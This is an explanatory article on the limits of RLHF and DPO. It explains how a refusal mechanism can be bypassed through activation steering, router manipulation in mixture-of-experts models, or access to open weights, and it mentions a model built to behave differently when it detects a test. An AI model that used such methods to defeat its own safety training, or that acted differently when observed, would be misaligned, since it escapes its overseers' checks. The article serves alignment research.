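# Limits of RLHF, DPO and other output-level alignment against attacks on a model's internal mechanisms

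## What do RLHF and DPO train, and what is inside the model they train?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Both start from a model that can already follow instructions and learn from comparisons in which a person marked one of two answers as better. Developers use them to make models helpful and polite, and to make them refuse requests for help with serious harm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls RLHF the canonical approach to aligning large language models and lists GPT-4 and Claude among the models trained with it.

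In both RLHF and DPO, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, depends only on how probable the model makes one answer or another. "Output-level training" is therefore a fair name for both methods, and for plain fine-tuning on example refusals. Several research groups think, roughly, that preference training shapes the distribution of answers given what a prompt means, but may leave the internal routes to those answers unprotected. Someone who disturbs the right part of the network could then bring back answers that training had suppressed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Moving the Safety Barrier* that standard DPO "does not constrain which internal route implements the preference". *RouteHijack* (2026) makes a similar claim about models that send each token through a different selection of sub-networks.

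The claim is partly mathematical and partly empirical. The training formulas show whether they contain a term for the network's internals. Experiments are needed to show whether those internals are fragile, and a model could well turn out to be robust in ways that nobody trained for. According to *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), researchers have judged preference methods mostly by behaviour, which confirms that the training worked but gives little insight into how the computation changed.

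### Answers as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

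Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. A model "refuses" a request when most of the probability for that prompt is on answers that decline, and the formula has no separate term for refusing.

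### From preferences to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes RLHF as three phases. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and use it until the end of training.

Next come the preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks one. Each comparison yields a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To turn such choices into numbers, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a labeller prefers $y_w$ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

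$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Labellers are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal rewards, and they choose the better answer about 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 2. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, which DPO later makes use of. Developers then train a reward model to estimate these hidden rewards by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

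In the last phase the language model itself learns to produce answers with a high reward, without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's answers to the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers is from the reference model's. It equals the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers drawn from the trained model, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

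The penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model. The reward model was trained on answers that resemble the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, the language model could also end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the weights. The standard alternative is a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores each one by reward minus penalty, and shifts the weights so that answers with good scores become more likely.

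Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this training the same formula as RLHF, except that the reward comes from the program's check instead of human preferences.

### The optimum, and why the harmful answer survives

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the model could take on any distribution of answers whatever. The objective then has exactly one maximum. *EXACT* (2026) contains a short derivation: differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, add a term that forces the probabilities to sum to one, and set the result to zero. The logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ comes out as $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Exponentiating gives

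$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of an answer is thus proportional to its probability under the reference model times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The maximum is unique because the objective is strictly concave for any positive $\beta$.

For example, suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives 60% probability to the harmful answer and 40% to a refusal. The refusal's reward is higher by 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The refusal's weight therefore grows by a factor of $\exp(2/0.5) = e^4 \approx 54.6$, from 0.4 to about 21.8, while the harmful answer's weight stays at 0.6. After dividing by the total weight of 22.4, the harmful answer's probability is about 2.7%, which is far below 60% but still above zero.

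The optimum stops there because eliminating the last harmful answers would increase the penalty slightly more than the reward. If the harmful answer has a reward of 0 and the refusal a reward of 2, a model that always refused would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.46, for a net score of 1.54. The optimal model, which still gives the harmful answer 2.7% of the time, gets an average reward of 1.95 and a penalty of 0.39, for a net score of 1.56.

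The result depends strongly on $\beta$: the harmful answer would keep a probability of 17% with $\beta = 1$, but only about 0.05% with $\beta = 0.25$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward answers among those the reference model supports. For any positive $\beta$ and finite reward, though, an answer that was possible under the reference model stays possible at the optimum.

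The formula shows that the optimum reweights the reference model's answers, making harmful ones less likely but not impossible. The 2.7% figure should not be taken as an estimate for real systems, and good preference training can make harmful answers to plain requests very rare. Li and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that had gone through RLHF for safety. With its internals undisturbed, it answered none of them.

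Real training also reaches this optimum only approximately. PPO and related methods optimise substitutes for the exact objective, and in practice they apply the KL penalty token by token, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. The objective averages over the prompts in the training set, so it has no term for a prompt unlike any of them, and the model's behaviour on such a prompt depends on how well the training generalises.

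### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues read the optimum backwards. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it would be the best. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real model. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

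$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it. $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, and the average is over the collected comparisons. The formula is the reward model's loss with each answer's reward replaced by $\beta$ times the log of its ratio. Developers can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons, as in ordinary supervised training, without a separate reward model and without having the language model generate answers during training.

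In the example above, a reward difference of 2 meant that labellers chose the refusal in 88% of comparisons. DPO on such data leads to the same probabilities as RLHF, 97.3% for the refusal and 2.7% for the harmful answer. At these probabilities, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.5 \times (\log\frac{0.973}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.027}{0.6})$, which is 2. In each comparison, the gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and it pushes harder the more the model's implied rewards contradict the label. At the start, the model equals the reference model and every comparison pushes with a strength of 0.5. At the optimum, the 88% of comparisons that favour the refusal each push with a strength of 0.12, the 12% that favour the harmful answer each push back with 0.88, and the two cancel.

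If every labeller chose the refusal, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and the probability of the harmful answer would shrink for as long as training lasted. The remaining 2.7% therefore comes from the finite reward difference in the example, and DPO does not guarantee a remaining probability of any particular size.

The loss depends on how probable the two answers are relative to each other, not on how probable either one is. *Suan* (2026) points out that methods of this type can therefore lower the probability of the preferred answer too, and often do in practice. If the reference model in the example had left a little probability for other answers, a trained model could put 20% on the refusal, 0.55% on the harmful answer and the remaining 79% on answers that no labeller ever saw. It would have the same loss on this pair as the model with 97.3% and 2.7%. Some of those other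 answers might be fine and some might not, so the training signal only partly constrains even the model's outputs.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* treats several of the many methods related to DPO, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, as special cases of one general objective. They differ in how they compare answers and how strongly they keep the model close to its starting point. In each of the formulas above, the weights $\theta$ appear only inside $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer.

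### Inside the network

In nearly all current systems, a transformer computes that probability. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that researchers still like because it is easy to analyze. The model turns each token into a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes it through 24 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from its final state. The numbers the model computes while processing a text, including those in the residual stream, are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

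Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps. Attention carries information between positions, so that the vector for one token can take in what came earlier in the text. A feed-forward block, also known as an MLP, then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium, and its output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

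Every neuron has two weight vectors, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. The neuron compares the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ with its key, passes the result through a nonlinear function $f$ to get a number $m_i$, and adds its value vector, multiplied by $m_i$, to the stream. If the value vector points towards swear words, a high $m_i$ makes swear words more likely. A neuron can keep its value vector but have almost no effect on a given text if $m_i$ is close to zero.

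Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral use gated units, which are more complicated neurons, but Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, note that the output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. Some newer models also change the residual stream. DeepSeek V4 has a wider residual path, and Kimi K3 connects the residuals of different layers through attention scores (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues studied models with the plain residual stream, and it is not obvious how closely their findings apply to the newest designs.

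A larger change is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer. It replaces the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small component, the router, that selects a few of them for each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the basic mechanism in three lines:

$$\mathbf{r} = \Psi\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r}), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\, \mathrm{FFN}_e(\mathbf{x})$$

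The router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $\Psi$ to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_e$. Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each weighted by its probability. Details vary between model families.

Suppose a layer has eight experts and $k$ is 2, as in the open model Mixtral 8x7B. If the top three probabilities are 0.40, 0.21 and 0.20, the third expert contributes nothing to this token, but a slight shift in the residual stream could make the router select it instead of the second. Small changes in the input to the neurons of an ordinary feed-forward block mostly produce small changes in their output, whereas the router either selects an expert or leaves it out entirely. This is one reason researchers became interested in the router as a weak point.

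This design is attractive because it reduces the computation needed for each token. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token. Later models have many more experts, each of them smaller. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), large models in 2026 usually select from many small experts for each token, sometimes with an additional path that all tokens share.

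### Reading and changing activations

Research on the inside of aligned models often uses linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find a direction that separates, for example, toxic text from harmless text. Lee and colleagues trained one on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using a dataset of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

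Activation patching tests cause and effect. Researchers run a model, replace some of its activations with values from another run or another version of the model, and measure how the output changes. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, patched whole layers between Llama-3.2-1B and its preference-tuned version. Yang and colleagues took a model that had not been trained for safety and gave chosen neurons the average activations they have after DPO, to measure how much those neurons contribute to DPO's reduction in toxicity.

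### Three levels of access

Patching requires control over the running model, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have. How much a weakness matters depends a great deal on what an attacker must be able to do to exploit it, so it helps to distinguish three levels of attacker capability.

- **Input access** means sending the model text (or images) and reading its answers. Customers of a closed model have this and usually nothing more.
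- **Activation access** means changing the model's activations while it runs, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream or overriding the router's selection. Whoever controls the software that runs the model has it.
- **Weight access** means changing the parameters themselves, by further training or by deleting parts of the network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this, and with it the other two.

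Security researchers often use a coarser division into "black-box" attacks, which need only inputs and outputs, and "white-box" attacks, which need the internals. This division overlooks that an attacker might study one model's internals to write a text that works on another, and that reading activations gives an attacker less power than changing them. Papers on MoE safety make finer distinctions. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for instance, deals with attackers who can only send prompts, and distinguishes them from methods that alter the routing at run time. A user of a closed model cannot set the activations at will, but can influence them through the choice of words, because every activation, and so every routing decision, is a function of the input text.

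Access to the weights of capable models is now common, and most of these models are MoE models. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is an MoE model. The September and October entries in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) include the MoE models Muse Spark Open from Meta (816 billion parameters), Kolibri-1 from Aleph Alpha (78 billion) and Step-5 Preview from StepFun. However, much of the research on model internals used dense models (those without experts) of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

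These open models are not far behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best proprietary models, and on 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind. Kimi's weights have been public since early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese news site IT之家. Even in a compressed four-bit format, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer with a consumer graphics card, so full control over a model of this size still requires paying for a server.

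## Why does training on outputs leave the inner workings open?

The RLHF and DPO losses depend on a model's weights only through the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on the training prompts therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. One may be much easier to manipulate than the other. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it also compares only distributions of answers.

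The losses are also computed only from activations that the training prompts and answers produce, so they place no condition on any others. Someone who changes the finished model's activations can put it into a state that never occurred in training, where its behaviour depends on how the training happens to generalise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and weights that produce those outputs. Output-level training falls between the two because it needs full access to the weights to compute gradients through every layer, but measures success only by the model's behaviour.

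### Can nearly equal outputs come from different mechanisms?

The most direct formal result is by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They study models that turn a text into a vector, called its embedding, and have one output vector per token. A token is more probable when its output vector lines up better with the embedding. They prove that two such models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions and still have very different embeddings.

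In the construction, one model's output vectors for the tokens point outward like the spokes of a wheel, and each text's embedding points along the spoke of the token that should come next. A second model has the same tokens in a different order around the wheel, and its embeddings are rearranged to match. If the spokes are long, both models put nearly all the probability on the same tokens, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero as the spokes get longer. But the two arrangements of embeddings stay as different as before, and no linear map turns one into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on a standard dataset and found that some had quite dissimilar representations despite performing about equally well.

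Nielsen and colleagues restate an older theorem that if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map. But the theorem covers only the last vector before the output, and earlier layers could still compute that vector in different ways.

A small KL divergence from the reference model therefore doesn't prove that the trained model works like it internally. In practice the two are probably similar, because preference training starts from the reference model's weights. That similarity is only partly good for safety, since the reference model's mechanisms include the ones that produce harmful answers. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) showed that plain fine-tuning on new data can fail to change a model's mechanisms, for example by leaving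 it dependent on a misleading cue it learned earlier.

### A model with a gate

A toy model shows how this could matter for refusals. Suppose a harmful request can take two paths through a network. A gate sends it to a path that always refuses with probability $g$. Otherwise it goes to a path that produces a harmful answer with probability $h$ and refuses the rest of the time. The probability of a harmful answer is then $(1-g)h$.

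| | $g$ | $h$ | Harm with the gate working | Harm with the gate forced open ($g=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong gate, harmful path | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Weak gate, repaired path | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Both versions refuse 99.1% of the time, so they get the same average reward, KL penalty and DPO loss. No test based only on their answers can tell them apart. But if someone disables the gate, one gives harmful answers fifty times as often as the other.

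Which version does training produce? For fine-tuning on example refusals, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of refusing:

$$L = -\log\big(1-(1-g)h\big)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{-h}{1-(1-g)h}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{1-g}{1-(1-g)h}$$

The gradient on $g$ is $h/(1-g)$ times the gradient on $h$. With $g=0.5$ and $h=0.9$, this factor is 1.8, so training closes the gate somewhat faster than it repairs the harmful path. As the gate closes, the factor grows. At $g=0.99$, with $h$ still at 0.9, it is 90, and the gradient on $h$ has dropped from 0.91 to 0.01. Few requests still reach the harmful path, so repairing it would hardly reduce the loss.

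If training adjusts $g$ and $h$ directly in small steps down the gradient, $h^2-(1-g)^2$ stays constant. Starting from $g=0.5$ and $h=0.9$, training cuts harmful answers to 0.9% when $g$ reaches 0.988, but $h$ is still 0.75. Forcing the gate open would then produce harmful answers 75% of the time. Any loss in which $g$ and $h$ appear only through the product $(1-g)h$, including the RLHF and DPO losses for this toy model, moves them along the same curve, though at a different speed. Real networks usually compute such probabilities from unbounded scores. If training adjusts the log-odds of $g$ and $h$ instead, $h$ is still about 0.81 when harmful answers fall to 0.9%.

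In the toy model, training tends to strengthen mainly the safeguard that starts out stronger, so it doesn't always hide a harmful path behind a gate. In this example, the gate already catches half of the requests before training, while the harmful path declines only one in ten. If the gate initially catches only 5%, with $h$ again at 0.9, training mostly repairs the path. When harm has fallen to 0.9%, $g$ is about 0.69, and forcing the gate open raises harm to only 3%.

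*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named a general form of this effect "gradient starvation". Once one feature handles the training examples, little gradient remains for learning any other. In one experiment, every picture of a dog was made brighter and every picture of a cat darker, and a network trained on them learned to go by brightness instead of the whiskers and body shapes that were still visible. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a slight shift made it possible to separate them along the horizontal axis alone, the network did not use the vertical one. In an MoE model, the router could act as the gate, and *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports a real case of this kind.

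### What theory says about reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so training rarely gets to correct a behaviour that rarely appears in those answers. With harm at 0.9%, only about one sampled answer in 111 gives an example of the harmful path's output. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a benefit of the same limit. Because such training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces, earlier safety training can act as a buffer against learning harmful behaviour later. In one environment, two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the task in harmful ways, while safety-trained chat models of the same size did so little or not at all.

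*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives where the training signal goes within an answer, assuming a harm score that depends only on the finished text. The gradient of expected harm is then a sum with one term per token. Each term is the covariance between the expected harm after that token and the direction in which the weights would move to make the token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing to the gradient. The same logic applies to the gate example, where the gate determines the outcome before the harmful path can affect it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a different approach to reach the related conclusion that DPO and fine-tuning change mainly the early tokens of an answer.

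A position with a zero term can still change, because all positions share the same weights. Young shows that updates driven by early tokens also shift later ones, in ways uncorrelated with harm. Young also says that the framework doesn't cover methods that work on activations. So the theorems describe where in an answer the pressure to be safe applies, but they don't show how a network computes a refusal. The step from tokens to internal paths in the paragraph above is an analogy.

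A more sweeping claim is that reinforcement learning only "redistributes" what a model can already do. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue that the ability to write harmful text therefore survives safety training, which only makes the model less likely to use it. They take the idea from two papers on training models to reason and apply it to safety. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a theorem about RLHF. It is consistent with the optimum of the RLHF objective, where every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. It doesn't settle the question about internals, because both versions of the gate model have the same redistributed probabilities.

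### Failures that more prompts can fix, and failures they cannot

Discussions of brittle alignment often run together two problems that call for different remedies.

A **coverage failure** happens when a model gives a bad answer because the input is too unlike its training prompts. In the gate model, this would be an unusual wording that the gate fails to catch. Developers could in principle fix it by training on more prompts, but there may be too many possible prompts for this to work in practice.

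An **identification failure** can occur even if the model answers every input correctly. The mechanism that produces the correct answers produces bad ones when someone alters it directly, for instance by setting $g$ to zero. Training on more prompts does not guarantee against this, because the outputs are already correct on all of them. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is unidentified if even unlimited data of a given kind could not determine it.

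Most of the theory so far is about test coverage. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish two models that agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a bridge over lava, and the bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. An agent that always avoids lava passes the test, and so does one that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are missing. The theorem assumes that such pairs of models exist, which makes it less surprising than it may sound. The paper's more informative result is a language model of this kind, built from Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It complied when the prompt made clear that a test was under way, and behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. According to the paper, internal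 evidence might distinguish such models, but researchers have not yet established which internal features go with robust alignment.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives conditions under which RLHF learns a policy that generalises from limited feedback, mainly that the training data sufficiently cover the relevant features. The paper also warns that developers who apply the result to safety-critical uses may underestimate errors if their model of human preferences is wrong. Shida and colleagues found that text inputs combining several known jailbreak techniques got past the safeguards of the open model gpt-oss-20b more often than the individual techniques did. Because these attacks used only text, this counts as a coverage failure.

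### Can text reach the states that direct changes reach?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs, can produce internal states that no prompt can produce. If prompts could produce every altered internal state, the two kinds of failure would be the same, and enough prompts would cover both.

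Prompts are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, and each produces one set of activations. Activations can vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues show that adding a steering vector almost surely leads to a state that no prompt produces, where the probability is over the random weights with which training begins. The result also covers vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Even if a vector is chosen to match the state from another prompt exactly, the match will almost surely fail at the next token.

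They also tested this on three small models, each with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that can recover a prompt from its activations worked on all the normal activations but failed at the first token on the steered ones. When they used the nearest available tokens instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which the model refused as usual.

The theorem rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can come close. A network may well behave similarly in two states that are close together, so an attacker probably doesn't need an exact match, and might not even need a close one. In one experiment, text inputs that got a small model to answer harmful requests moved its activations further from the steered state, so text and steering seem to produce the same behaviour by different means. Mishra and colleagues conclude that success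 with steering is no evidence that users can do the same with text, and they want evaluations to report the two separately. One version of Llama-3-8B, trained to withstand changes to its activations, answered none of 572 harmful requests under a simple text attack but 91% of them under steering.

To exploit a mechanism that training leaves open, an attacker needs direct access to the model's internals. Withholding that access may be enough to protect a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has it.

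*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that any training could close the gap completely. It covers transformers that normalise the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step, as most modern ones do. Such a step has the form $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the vector to a bounded size, so the output of $f$ is also bounded. The step produces a target $y$ when $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side is a continuous function of $x$ that maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it must leave at least one point in the ball unchanged, and that point is the required $x$. The same holds for all steps in sequence, so for any output, some set of input vectors produces it.

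The proof makes no assumption about training, so it also applies to models whose training sets targets for activations. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result on GPT-2 by finding input vectors for which its last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, too recent to be in the training data. They note that the theorems don't directly apply to text prompts, which can only select from a fixed list of input vectors, and that a suitable input might be too hard to find. Still, it seems nobody should expect a model to stay safe under arbitrary changes to its internals. It is more useful to measure how large or precise a change must be before the model stops refusing. Training could plausibly raise that threshold, much as the repaired path in the gate model makes opening the gate far less rewarding.

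### How much does the argument prove?

The gate model treats $g$ and $h$ as independent numbers, but a real network uses the same weights for many purposes. An update that strengthens refusal might also weaken the harmful path, or damage something useful. Real training also includes many different prompts. Suppose one of them gets past the gate nine times out of ten, so $g$ is 0.1, and $h$ is still 0.9. The gradient on $h$ is then about 4.7, roughly 470 times the gradient at $g=0.99$. Training on prompts that partly defeat the gate would therefore weaken the harmful path behind it. Work on coverage could thus reduce identification failures too, although this isn't guaranteed.

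Training also favors some of the solutions that fit the data over others. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar distributions and representations. Large models may therefore vary less internally than the theorems permit, but this would help only if the mechanism they share is robust.

Output-level training does change a model's internal weights, because gradients reach them, but the change can be slight. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained models on artificial tasks where they could track each capability. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought the old capability back. Large language models may not always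 work this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that evidence from selected models is compatible with shallow changes but does not establish that later training affects only style or leaves core reasoning circuits unchanged everywhere.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that the choice of output-level loss affects a model's inner workings. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and with the preference method ORPO. All three losses depend only on the probabilities of text, yet they produced different refusal directions. In all three models, the version trained on reasoning differed most from the other two. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests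 peaked in the middle layers after training on plain answers or with ORPO, but rose only gradually through the network after training on reasoning.

So a loss that sets no target for the internals can still shape them consistently. But the models' behaviour differed too, so the experiment doesn't show different mechanisms behind the same behaviour. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for Gemma was 44% after training on plain answers, 39% after training on reasoning and 3% after ORPO. The training data also differed somewhat, since ORPO needs pairs of answers and used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000.

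*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. For a cleaner test, it proposes adding a second system that behaves the same in the evaluation but was produced differently. Researchers would disturb both systems and compare how they recover.

The same argument applies beyond RLHF and DPO to other training that judges a model by its output, including pretraining, fine-tuning on example refusals and reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It also applies to useful abilities such as arithmetic, which no term in the loss protects against tampering with the model's activations. The argument gives no reason to think that RLHF leaves a model more fragile than other output-level methods do, and it cannot establish how fragile any particular model is.

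## What does DPO change inside a model?

In the gate model, training could reduce harmful answers by closing the gate or by repairing the harmful path behind it. Comparing a real network before and after DPO suggests which is closer to the truth. Researchers first did this for toxic language, which is easier to score than refusal. They found that DPO left the parts of the model that produce toxic text almost intact but made the model use them less. They disagree about whether it does so by suppressing a few neurons or by shifting nearly all of them slightly.

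### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues published the first detailed case in 2024. They first looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic words. Using a linear probe for toxic text, which is a direction in the residual stream, they found 128 feed-forward neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction. One of these vectors mainly makes swear words more likely, and another favors words like "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To test whether such vectors affect the output, they subtracted the most toxic one from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score from an automatic classifier fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

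They then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was a toxic alternative. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, so each vector turned by less than about 8 degrees. The toxic value vectors were therefore still in the model, but their activations, $m_i$, had dropped.

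The neurons' keys had barely changed either, so the residual stream must have moved away from them. Lee and colleagues found this shift, which had much the same direction for different prompts, and traced it to small changes in many earlier neurons. Such changes can have a large effect if they push the stream in the same direction. One of the most toxic neurons is in layer 19, and the layers before it contain about 78,000 neurons. If each of these pushed the stream by 0.001 in the same direction, the total would be 78, whereas pushes in random directions would mostly cancel and leave about 0.3.

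Most of the earlier value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the shift. They still contribute to it because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative $m_i$ instead of zero. Multiplying a vector's change by this negative number reverses its direction, which adds a small amount to the shift. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, so there are many of these small contributions.

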